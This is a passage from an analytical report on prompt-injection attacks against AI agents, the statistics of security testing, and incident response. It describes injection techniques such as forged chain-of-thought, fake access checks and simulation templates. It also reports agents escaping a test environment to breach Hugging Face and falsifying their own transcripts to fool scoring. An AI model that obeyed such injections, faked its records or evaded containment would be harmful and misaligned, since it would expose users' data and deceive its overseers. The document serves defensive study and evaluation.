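GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI was still testing new safeguards for Vendy when it published the results.

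An early version of GPT-Red discovered a technique called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which plants text that imitates the target model's own reasoning. In a sample that OpenAI published, a user asks for customer interviews about a database. A file in the search results contains forged reasoning, which includes a fake system rule that requires the model to upload a folder to an outside address. GPT-5.1 obeys the fake rule, while GPT-5.6 ignores it. Such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

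This is a large improvement, but it does not fully fix the vulnerability. After several model releases, OpenAI can say only that a technique it discovered itself works less than 10% of the time.

Progress is also uneven between direct and indirect injections. OpenAI's most quoted figure is that Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attacker writes the prompt. For indirect injections, the kind that threatens the mail agent, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest of the three models. Sol's failure rate is thus about 75 times as high for indirect injections as for direct ones. TechRepublic rightly adds that these percentages don't give the probability of a breach in production, where most attackers would be weaker than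 GPT-Red.

Results on known attacks show the same trend over a longer period. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and 1.000 is a perfect score. The second column gives scores for stronger versions of the attacks, which target web search and calls to other tools.

| Model | Connectors (links to outside accounts and data) | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
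| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The connector test can no longer show any improvement, but it is the only injection test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update to the model. Sol again scores 1.000 on it.

### Faster repairs at Google

Google runs a similar process for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Google DeepMind (2025) called the manual search for weaknesses slow and inefficient, and built an automated system to probe Gemini constantly. Gavish writes that staff reproduce a newly found attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. A program then generates variants, and Google keeps some of these out of training so that it can use them to test the repaired defences.

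Google's account is more useful than OpenAI's on how to choose a repair. Retraining a model is slow, so Google responds to urgent attacks by reconfiguring a central policy engine. The engine can require user confirmation, clean up web addresses, restrict which tools the agent may use one after another, or block a particular text pattern. Attackers can easily evade a pattern block by rewording their text, but the block may hold off one campaign while Google retrains its classifiers and, eventually, Gemini.

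Google tests whether a repair worked by simulating attacks on its products with the new defence on and off. That is the right comparison, but Gavish publishes none of the results. The post reports a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic attack data, which is a measure of activity and little evidence of how safe Gmail users are.

### Attacks found by outsiders

Automated attackers miss some kinds of attack. OpenAI concedes that finding attacks spread over several turns or hidden in images still requires human testers, according to GMagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*. Developers therefore also offer bug bounties to outsiders who find new attacks.

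OpenAI's first bounty programme, which Pringle (2023) reported in April, did not cover faults in a model's behaviour. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's reason, that such faults "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is still a fair description of prompt injection. But in March 2026, OpenAI opened a public programme that accepts injections that hijack a user's agent and make it leak data or take a harmful action (OpenAI, 2026). Before that, researchers could take part only by invitation, according to heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security*.

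The new programme covers Atlas and the coding agent Codex, among other products. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top payment at $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear suggestions for fixing it. OpenAI decides the amount. It has offered much more for some other attacks, including $25,000 in an earlier challenge for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten forbidden questions about biological and chemical risks.

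An injection has to work at least 50% of the time to qualify for the new bounty. The forged promise that made the mail agent attach tax documents worked in three attempts out of ten, so it would earn nothing. Yet at that rate, an attacker who sent it to 10,000 mailboxes would cause about 3,000 leaks. The rule presumably spares OpenAI's staff from chasing reports they can't reproduce. Requiring, say, 20 successes in 100 recorded attempts would do that too, without excluding an attack like this one.

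Google also pays for injection reports and invites researchers to live events where they attack features before release. Public competitions bring in many more people. The competition NIST reported on, which drew 250,000 attempts, required entrants to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer.

Hidden attacks like this are hard to catch through live monitoring, the other way to find new attacks. The mail agent's user reads a normal summary and has no reason to report a problem, so a monitor has to examine the agent's actions. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its products and feeds the techniques it finds to its attacking model. Some attacks do damage only after the agent has finished. Fortune (2025) describes one that a user demonstrated soon after Atlas launched, in which buttons on a web page contained hidden "copy to clipboard" actions. An agent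 that clicked one could leave a malicious link on the clipboard for its user to paste later.

### The risk users carry before a repair

Critics object that this approach uses the public as test subjects. Between an attack's discovery and its repair, users are exposed to a weakness that most of them don't know exists. OpenAI also leaves some of the defence to users, advising them to keep Atlas logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check every confirmation carefully, and avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The mail agent's user makes a similar request when asking it to summarise the unread mail and answer anything urgent, but the company bought the agent to handle such requests.

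All software ships with unknown flaws, as defenders of quick repair can point out, but this justifies releasing an agent only if the harm it could do before a repair is tolerable. A week of exposure could be very harmful if the agent can send tax documents, but it matters little if the agent only reads public web pages while logged out.

A better reply is that a developer can restrict the agent while repairing it. OpenAI puts its rules for user confirmation in the instructions its models receive, partly so that it can update them quickly when it finds a problem. Blockchain News describes another OpenAI control, Safe Url, which detects when an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party. The software then shows the user the data and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. This control can stop a leak even if nobody has seen the injection before.

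### Whether retraining stops the next attack

If a thousand attacks would work on an agent and a repair stops only the hundred that the developer found, criminals can still use the other nine hundred. Constantly attacking the agent is therefore worthwhile only if training it on some attacks also protects it against others.

Training a model on successful attacks seems to protect it unevenly. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini this way and then attacked it again. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email tests, but only from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar tests. The success rate of old attacks had fallen from 92% to 18%, which made the defences look much better than they were. The researchers conclude that training alone can't fully solve the problem.

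Those tests are from 2025, and newer models resist far better. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra allow a rough check on whether the training carries over to other kinds of attack. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the success rate fell about eighteenfold for GPT-Red's indirect attacks, but only about threefold for the human-written attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark. The first figure counts single attempts and the second allows 15, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, Astra improved against attacks that GPT-Red didn't write, though it seems to have improved most against the kind of attacker OpenAI trains with.

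### A developer that grades itself

TechRepublic objects to the GPT-Red figures because OpenAI trains both the attacker and the defender, decides what counts as a successful attack, and chooses which results to publish. It calls for independent tests. The objection applies even if OpenAI reports its results honestly, because an attacker and a defender trained together may share a blind spot. GPT-Red's measured success rate would then fall while an outsider's method kept working.

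SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI is keeping its attacker, GPT-Red, internal, which is reasonable when the aim is to find attacks. GPT-Red is strong because it can read reasoning that OpenAI hides from the public, and releasing it would give criminals a very good tool. But outsiders can measure the repaired agent without GPT-Red. A test institute could keep its own set of attacks secret, run them before and after each update, and publish both attack success rates with the dates.

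The mail agent's team can do this itself on a small scale. Its nightly replay of fixed attacks shows whether a provider's update helped on the company's own kind of mail. The team could also run a few attacks it has never sent to the provider, to see whether the improvement extends beyond what the provider trained on.

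## How much a passed security test proves

The mail agent has completed 60 trials, then 300, then two days with a human tester, without leaking a document. People who favour a numerical threshold would treat this as the main reason to release it. Those who favour limits would find it reassuring only about the attackers the team happened to use, and those who favour constant testing would expect the result to go out of date. The three approaches differ mainly on how well a test result predicts what will happen with more attempts of the same kind, with attackers who try something new, and in the agent's daily work.

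### What a clean run rules out

Suppose each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. All $n$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention, a clean run rules out any value of $p$ for which that probability is below 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the highest rate that survives, called the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 60 trials with no successful attack, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 5%, and after 300 it is 1%. Halving the bound takes twice as many trials, and no number of trials brings it to zero.

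The mail agent passes its gate only if it leaks nothing during the test. The table shows how often agents with different true leak rates would pass such a gate.

| True leak rate | 60 trials | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 22% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 55% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

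An agent that leaks once in 200 attempts on average passes a 300-trial test about one time in five. An agent that is five times safer fails the same test about one time in four, so two teams with identical agents could easily get opposite results. If ten nightly runs of 300 trials all finish without a leak, a team can pool them into 3,000 trials and get a tighter bound on the leak rate, as long as neither the agent nor the attacks changed in between.

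All these figures assume independent attempts, but the mail agent's 300 trials are 10 attempts in each of 30 scenarios. If a forged promise works once, it will probably work again in the same scenario. In the extreme case, all ten attempts in a scenario have the same result, and the 300 trials provide no more evidence than 30 would. The upper bound is then nearly 10%. The correct upper bound lies somewhere between 1% and 10%, but the team can't tell where from a clean run, because it has no successful attacks to show how they cluster.

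The same caution applies to the best result in Anthropic's browser tests, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, for a total of 1,290. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.23%. Counting scenarios instead of attempts raises it to 2.3%. One attempt succeeded against the older Opus 4.8, which puts its upper bound at about 0.37% when counting attempts. The table's 0% for Opus 5 and 0.08% for Opus 4.8 are therefore no evidence that Opus 5 is safer with auto mode on, although the runs without safeguards do show a large difference between the models.

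### Repeated attempts and unequal scenarios

The formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, predicted far more successes against Opus 4.5 after a hundred attempts than Gray Swan measured. A simple model that divides the scenarios into two groups accounts for nearly all of the gap.

Imagine 100 scenarios. In 63 of them, each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working, and in the other 37 nothing ever works. The share of scenarios that fall within $k$ attempts is then

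$$0.63 \times \left(1 - 0.925^k\right).$$

The first row below has the measured rates, as reported by The Decoder.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| Every scenario equally hard | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| 63 vulnerable scenarios, 37 immune | 4.7% | 34% | 63% |

Real scenarios surely don't divide neatly into two groups, but the example shows why the measured curve flattens. After a hundred attempts, attacks have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, so further attempts are mostly against the resistant ones.

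The other 37 may still be vulnerable. If an attack worked on them once in 10,000 tries on average, the share broken after a hundred attempts would rise only from 63% to 63.4%, which a test of this size could not detect. But an attacker who made 10,000 tries would break most of them.

Anthropic's coding tests of the same model show even stronger clustering. With extended thinking, Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for an attacker with 200 attempts, while independent attempts would give 45%. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%, against a prediction of 75%. The attacker could refine its attack over the 200 attempts, which should have raised the measured rates, so a few weak scenarios must have accounted for most of the successes.

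An average over scenarios therefore makes the typical task look more dangerous than it is and the weakest task look much safer. In the example above, a single attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time on average, but an attacker who has found a vulnerable scenario has a 90% chance of success within 30 attempts. The mail agent's team should look at the results for each scenario before the total.

### How many trials it takes to notice a regression

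Say a provider updates the model and the mail agent's true attack success rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of trials each version needs:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.02$, $n$ is about 2,300 trials per version. These trials would take four hours per version if run one at a time at the speed *ToolFence* measured for an undefended agent.

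Comparing two consecutive nights of the 300-trial nightly suite would detect the doubling about one time in six. The short suite of 60 trials can reliably detect only a very large increase, such as from 1% to roughly 15%. A team that blocks a release whenever the rate is higher than the night before will therefore mostly be reacting to chance, and it will learn very little from an unchanged rate.

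Small suites can still justify blocking a release in two cases. One is a harm with a limit of zero, where a single confirmed leak is enough to block the release, whatever the sample size. The other is the return of a known attack that used to work often. The forged promise succeeded in three attempts out of ten, so ten runs would catch its return 97% of the time. But the pipeline runs each regression test only twice on later changes, which would catch it 51% of the time. If the three variants that the engineer added each work as often as the original, running all four tests twice gives a 94% chance of catching the fault.

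For everything else, the team can make its test more sensitive without running thousands of trials. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes only about 200 trials per version, because the difference is ten times as large as between 1% and 2%. The team can get rates that high by turning safeguards off or by keeping a set of difficult scenarios in which the current agent often fails. If the rate doubles in these tests, that is a warning about the model itself, though the finished agent's rate may not have doubled.

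Developers' published figures should be read the same way. With probes on and extended thinking off, attack success against Opus 5 in computer use appeared to rise from 0.39% to 0.43%, but Anthropic points out that this is one extra success in 2,800 attempts and can't be distinguished from noise. In Anthropic's coding results, attacks succeeded 0.56% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5, each over 8,000 attempts. That difference would be significant if the attempts were independent. Counted by scenario, however, attacks succeeded in 13 of 40 for Opus 5 and 7 of 40 for Sonnet 5, a difference that could easily be chance.

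### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Running more trials makes an estimate more precise, but only for the kind of attack tested. Real attackers study the target before choosing their attacks, and several studies have measured how much difference that makes.

An early example came from the US government's AI testing centre, part of NIST, then called the AI Safety Institute and now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Technical Blog*, first published in January 2025, reports tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the simulated offices of AgentDojo. The model resisted known attacks much better than the previous version did, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random selection of user tasks and testing them on tasks they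 had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The results on the separate set of tasks show that the red-teamers had found a general weakness and had not simply tuned their wording to the test. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which the red-teamers had not used when writing them. Anyone who had seen only the fixed test would have correctly concluded that the new version was better than the old one, but would have underestimated the new version's vulnerability by a factor of seven.

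*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of this kind, tested defences instead of a model. The researchers attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and other groups, so they had no obvious interest in making defences look weak.

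In their automated attacks, a program writes a batch of injections, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the best injections, and in another, the attacking model is trained on its successes. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table covers the prompt injection defences for which they give a success rate.

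| Defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Also a classifier | 71% |
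| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The successful attacks were often ordinary text. One presented the harmful action as an access check that the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent treats the harmful action as part of that request. Another told the agent that company policy required it to log a calendar change by deleting a "temporary tracking file". A classifier strict enough to catch that sentence would also block a lot of legitimate office email.

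Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken and deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so their results don't show what an attack would cost a criminal. Against the classifiers, the attacking program also received the classifier's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. But MELON failed 76% of the time against a program given no information about it, so inside information was not always necessary.

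All 12 defences try to make the model behave well or to detect malicious text, and none restricts what a hijacked agent can reach. The study is strong evidence against relying on a low measured attack success rate. It provides no evidence against restrictions such as blocking mail to outside addresses, because it did not test them.

It also bears on the mail agent's nightly suite, which uses an automated attacker. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison is slightly unfair to the program, because hundreds of people had more chances than it did. Still, the mail agent had only one human tester, for two days. Her failure to break it is some evidence of resistance, but much weaker evidence than if a crowd competing for prize money had failed.

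### Two competitions, a year apart

Public competitions come closest to that standard. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes worth over $170,000. They broke every model in every type of scenario. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The overall success rate per attempt was lower, about 3.4%, because a session could contain many attempts.

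*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. The tested models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one try, and most did so in close to 100% after ten. These attacks had already worked on some model, so the rates are higher than an attacker starting from scratch would achieve.

Anthropic has since retired this older benchmark. The near-perfect scores of Anthropic's models reflect real progress against the attack techniques of early 2025. Finding out whether they also reflect general resistance required letting people attack newer models with newer techniques.

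*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the follow-up, the competition that NIST wrote about. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against even the best model at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate leaves out attacks that worked but left a visible trace, because an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to count as a success. According to the paper's breakdown, the model concealed the attack in only about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies it took that action in roughly 2% of attempts. An employer whose tax documents were sent to a stranger would count the attack as a success whether or not the model concealed it.

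The number of successful attacks grew at a roughly constant rate for every model. If a model had only a few weaknesses, one might expect growth to slow as participants used them up. But the organisers removed only exact copies of earlier attacks, so participants could sustain the growth by rewording attacks that had already worked.

The organisers also took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. The 44 attacks in the test set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, but attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

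A test set that reuses attacks collected from weaker models will make a stronger model look almost invulnerable, because those attacks rarely work on stronger models. Opus 5's 0.56% attack success rate in coding may therefore understate its vulnerability, since the attacker had learned on earlier models. The effect may be small, though, because the attacker trained directly on the computer-use scenarios had a success rate of only 0.54%.

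*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, found the same contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks on a smaller scale. Jannawar tried 279 known attack prompts on three test applications, and the hardened application resisted all of them. A genetic algorithm then scored each reply on criteria such as whether the model had refused or leaked information, and generated new prompts from the most successful ones. It broke through on all three applications within three to five generations. The result is weaker evidence than the competitions because Jannawar designed both the targets and the attack, and the tests measured only the models' written replies, not the actions of an agent with tools.

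The two studies from 2026 confirm that, for models up to late 2025, adaptive attackers did much better than fixed tests predicted. Neither study tested Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the gap has closed since.

### Near-zero rates and live products

The best evidence that it may be closing is Opus 5's clean run in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the result a big deal. It is worth taking seriously because professionals devised the attacks and, even without safeguards, the improvement over Opus 4.8 was far too large to be chance.

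Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack in Anthropic's computer-use tests, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards. Anthropic considered the test saturated and said it would develop stronger attacks. The system card for the next version, Opus 4.6, reports that attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time in computer use. The published figures don't show whether the attacker had improved or the model had become weaker. Either way, the Opus 4.5 result did not prove that agents could use graphical interfaces safely.

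Opus 5's card also lacked results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the newest model directly. Earlier cards had included such results, but Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card in July. The 0% therefore comes from a test that Anthropic designed and ran, and outsiders with a financial incentive to disprove it had not yet tried to do so.

Some attacks on live products would not appear in these tests. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways over about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an extension with nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The extension did not check that a click came from a person, so another extension in the same browser could fake a click with six lines of code and make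 Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking.

This attack is harder to spread than a planted email because the victim must first install the malicious extension. It also doesn't show an injection getting past auto mode, so it doesn't contradict the result of 0 out of 129. But even perfect resistance to text on web pages would not have prevented it, because the model received what looked like a proper request from its user. The injection test examined the model and its safeguards, but the flaw was in the software that determines whose request the model is carrying out. The theft of Cline's publishing token involved a similar gap, since the danger came from a cache that the agent shared with another job.

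Tests can also exaggerate the danger. In the 2026 competition, participants saw the whole conversation before their injection and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But participants could not build up an attack over several exchanges, and they could change only one piece of text. A real attacker has less information but more ways to attack, so the rate in a test may be higher or lower than the rate in daily use, and the deployer cannot tell which from the test.

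### What the team can write in its release note

The easiest claim to defend is that one version resists a set of attacks better than another. The team needs to use the same attacks and scoring for both versions and run enough trials, but it doesn't need to know how realistic the attacks are. If the old version leaked in 40 of 200 difficult trials and the new one leaked in 10 of 200, the new one is better against those attacks. Such a claim can be true even when a new attack succeeds four times out of five, as CAISI's study shows.

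The next step is to give an upper bound for a stated attacker. The team has to describe the attacker along with the bound, including whether it trained on this agent or on an older one. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken. The strength of a clean result therefore depends on how hard somebody tried to break the defence, which is more informative than the number of trials.

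Passing a test does not show that the agent is safe in use, because safety also depends on how many attackers will write to the agent, what they will invent, and whether the surrounding software has a flaw like the forged click. A threshold can keep out an agent that is clearly too weak, but the team needs more than a passing result to justify a release. Permission checks give firmer evidence of protection against the specific harms they cover, but they depend on someone having thought of every route to those harms. Continuous testing can find a missed route later, but until it does, its clean results have the same limits as any other passed test.

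An accurate note for the mail agent would therefore read something like this:

*An automated attacker that could see the agent's reactions made 300 attempts in 30 scenarios, with safeguards on. A human tester tried for two days. No private data left the company. For attacks of this kind, the success rate is probably below 1% if attempts are independent, but up to one scenario in ten could still be vulnerable. We have not tested attacks through other software on the user's computer. If an attack succeeds, the mail server will hold any message to a new outside address until the user approves it.*

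## What a team does when a vulnerability is found

The mail agent has been in service for 140 days when an outside researcher writes to the company's security address. An employee had agreed to help her test the agent, so she sent him an email that looked like a supplier's billing requirement. Over the next few days, he asked the agent for 15 summaries as usual. While writing three of them, it copied lines from other messages into a web address on her server and opened it. He saw no approval prompt because the mail server holds email to new outside addresses for approval but doesn't control web requests.

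One team member takes charge of the case and starts a written timeline. He asks the researcher for the original email as a file, the time of each attempt, and her server's record of what arrived. That record contains real company mail, so he also asks her to delete her copy once he has his. So far she has shown a vulnerability. The company also has an incident if someone else has already used it, which the team can't tell until it has searched its logs.

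### Reproducing an attack that works one time in five

An engineer replays the email in the fake office. Ten replays without a leak are not enough to close the case, because an attack that works 20% of the time fails ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Fourteen replays bring that risk below 5%. Even fourteen may be too few, because the 20% estimate comes from only three successes in 15 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%, and at 4% she would need about 70 replays for similar confidence. At the speed assumed for the nightly suite, 70 replays take about seven minutes.

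The replay also has to match the original conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants identified a difficulty in reproducing incidents, because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. The engineer therefore restores the model version, instructions and safeguards from that week. None of 70 replays produces a leak when the agent's memory is empty, but 11 of 70 do when it contains a copy of the employee's notes. When the agent first read the email, it had saved a note that supplier invoices must be registered at the researcher's address, and the leaks came in later sessions.

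The team then rates the severity. This case gets the highest rating because private data can leave the company, anyone can send the email, and the user only has to ask for a summary. The modest success rate doesn't lower the rating, because an attacker can send the same email to every mailbox. NIST and its partner agencies advise organisations to settle their criteria and severity scores before an incident, but they list severity scores among the areas for future work, so each company still has to write its own scale.

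When a vulnerability gets the top rating, the person in charge can switch off the mail agent's web access immediately, without a meeting. Staff lose web searches for a while, but he can restore access in a minute if the shutdown proves unnecessary.

### Finding every deployment with the same weakness

The researcher tested one employee's agent, but the company may run others that are vulnerable to the same email. The recruitment department has a copy with different instructions, and finance is trying out an older version. To find them, the team needs an up-to-date inventory of the company's agents.

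| Inventory record | What the team looks up |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Which agents run the model that followed the email |
| Instructions | Which agents have orders to meet suppliers' requirements |
| Tools | Which agents can open web addresses |
| Permissions and credentials | Which mailboxes each agent can read, and with which tokens |
| Memory | Where each agent's notes are, and which session wrote them |
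| Connected software | Which other programs open links or files that an agent produces |
| Owner and dates | Whom to call, and which version was running on a given day |

The inventory needs dates because it has to show what each agent could access in the past as well as now. An agent that lost its web access last month is safe from this attack now, but it could have leaked mail before then.

Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, gave the NIST workshop a similar list. He recommends that companies catalogue the accounts and keys their software uses, map where data flows, and document how each system fails. He also recommends a single decision tree for containment, which records what the company can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. In his experience, the teams that respond well did the governance work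 before an incident.

The team searches the inventory for any agent that reads outside text, can see private data, and can open web addresses or pass them to software that does. The search finds the recruitment and finance agents. The recruitment agent uses another company's model, and 70 replays against it produce no leak. The team still treats it as affected, because 70 clean runs rule out only success rates above about 4%.

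An inventory lists only what people remembered to enter, so the team also checks that every active token in the token service belongs to a listed agent. One token belongs to an unlisted test copy that a developer set up in the spring and forgot.

OpenAI had a similar surprise in July 2026, after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the model family mainly responsible was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI says, it found another, little-used version from the same family and shut that down too.

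### Searching the logs for earlier use

The team now has to find out whether anyone used the weakness before the researcher did. For each run of the agent, the harness should have recorded:

- the text the model received, with the source of each part
- every tool request in full, including those that a permission check refused
- what each tool returned
- every note the agent read or saved
- what the user saw and approved
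- the version of the whole bundle, from model to safeguards.

A search for the researcher's server address finds only her own three successful attacks. Another attacker would use a different server and different wording, so the team searches for the attack's effect instead. It looks for web addresses that contain text from a mailbox, and for destinations that nobody else in the company has visited. The team finds that six weeks earlier, a finance employee's agent opened a similar address on a server that nobody recognises, so the company now has an incident.

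The search should go back to the day the attack first became possible, which for the mail agent is the day it went into service. But the company deletes these logs after 90 days, so it has no record of the agent's first 50 days. The team should report that gap in its findings, because "we found no earlier use" would suggest that it had searched that period. The mailboxes keep old messages for years, so the team can partly fill the gap by scanning them for outside mail with similar requests or hidden text and replaying anything suspicious in the fake office.

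Keeping logs for 90 days would have been barely enough at OpenAI. The first known case of an agent writing a file where it shouldn't was on 20 April, 90 days before the 19 July alert that led to the discovery. A company that kept logs for 30 days would have lost all records from May, when the agents started leaving messages for one another.

In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company whose agents work under similar conditions therefore has good reason to search its old records for breaches, even when nobody has complained.

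Keeping more logs creates security and legal risks. A full record of the mail agent's runs contains much of the staff's correspondence, so a thief might learn more from the log than from any single mailbox. Privacy rules may also require the company to delete what it doesn't need. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the federal practices on evidence with their retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident. The mail agent's company could, for example, keep full text for 90 days and then keep only tool requests, destinations and message identifiers for a year.

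### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

The agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence, although asking for it would be quicker. The planted text may have included an instruction to leave the leak out of its summary, and an attacker's note may still be in its memory when someone asks. Even an honest answer would be unreliable, because the model writes its explanation from the text currently in its context, which may not include the session in which the leak happened.

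Records that an agent can influence have a similar weakness. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how agents worked out ways to falsify their own transcripts. They learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scoring program would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the task properly. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small-scale falsifications.

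The mail agent's team can guard against this by comparing two records. The harness records every web request the agent asks for, and the company's network gateway, which the agent can't write to, records every request that leaves. Each gateway entry should match one from the harness, and the team can start its investigation with any entry that doesn't.

Large investigations also rely on AI to read the records. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files to analyze, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The federal practices recommend having people verify the key facts and cross-checking with models from a different family than the one under investigation.

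### Stopping the agent without destroying evidence

Each containment measure leaves some risk. Switching off web access stopped the leak the researcher found, but the agent still has the attacker's note and a valid mailbox token.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one tool | Leaks through that tool | Other tools, and other software that opens links |
| Revoke the tokens | Further use of the mailbox | Data already copied, and any key that can make new tokens |
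| Stop the agent | Everything the agent does itself | Messages in the outbox and scheduled jobs |
| Remove poisoned notes | Repeats in later sessions | The email, which the agent may read again |
| Roll back the model or instructions | Faults that came with the latest version | Older faults, and notes saved since |

The order matters because several of these measures destroy evidence. If the team deletes the note first, it may never learn which email created it. The team first pauses the affected agents and blocks their outgoing connections, which takes seconds and deletes nothing. It then copies the notes, the email, the run records and the whole release bundle to storage that no agent can reach. It revokes tokens and deletes notes only after that. OpenAI did much the same with a compromised server on 5 July, when responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents'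 credentials.

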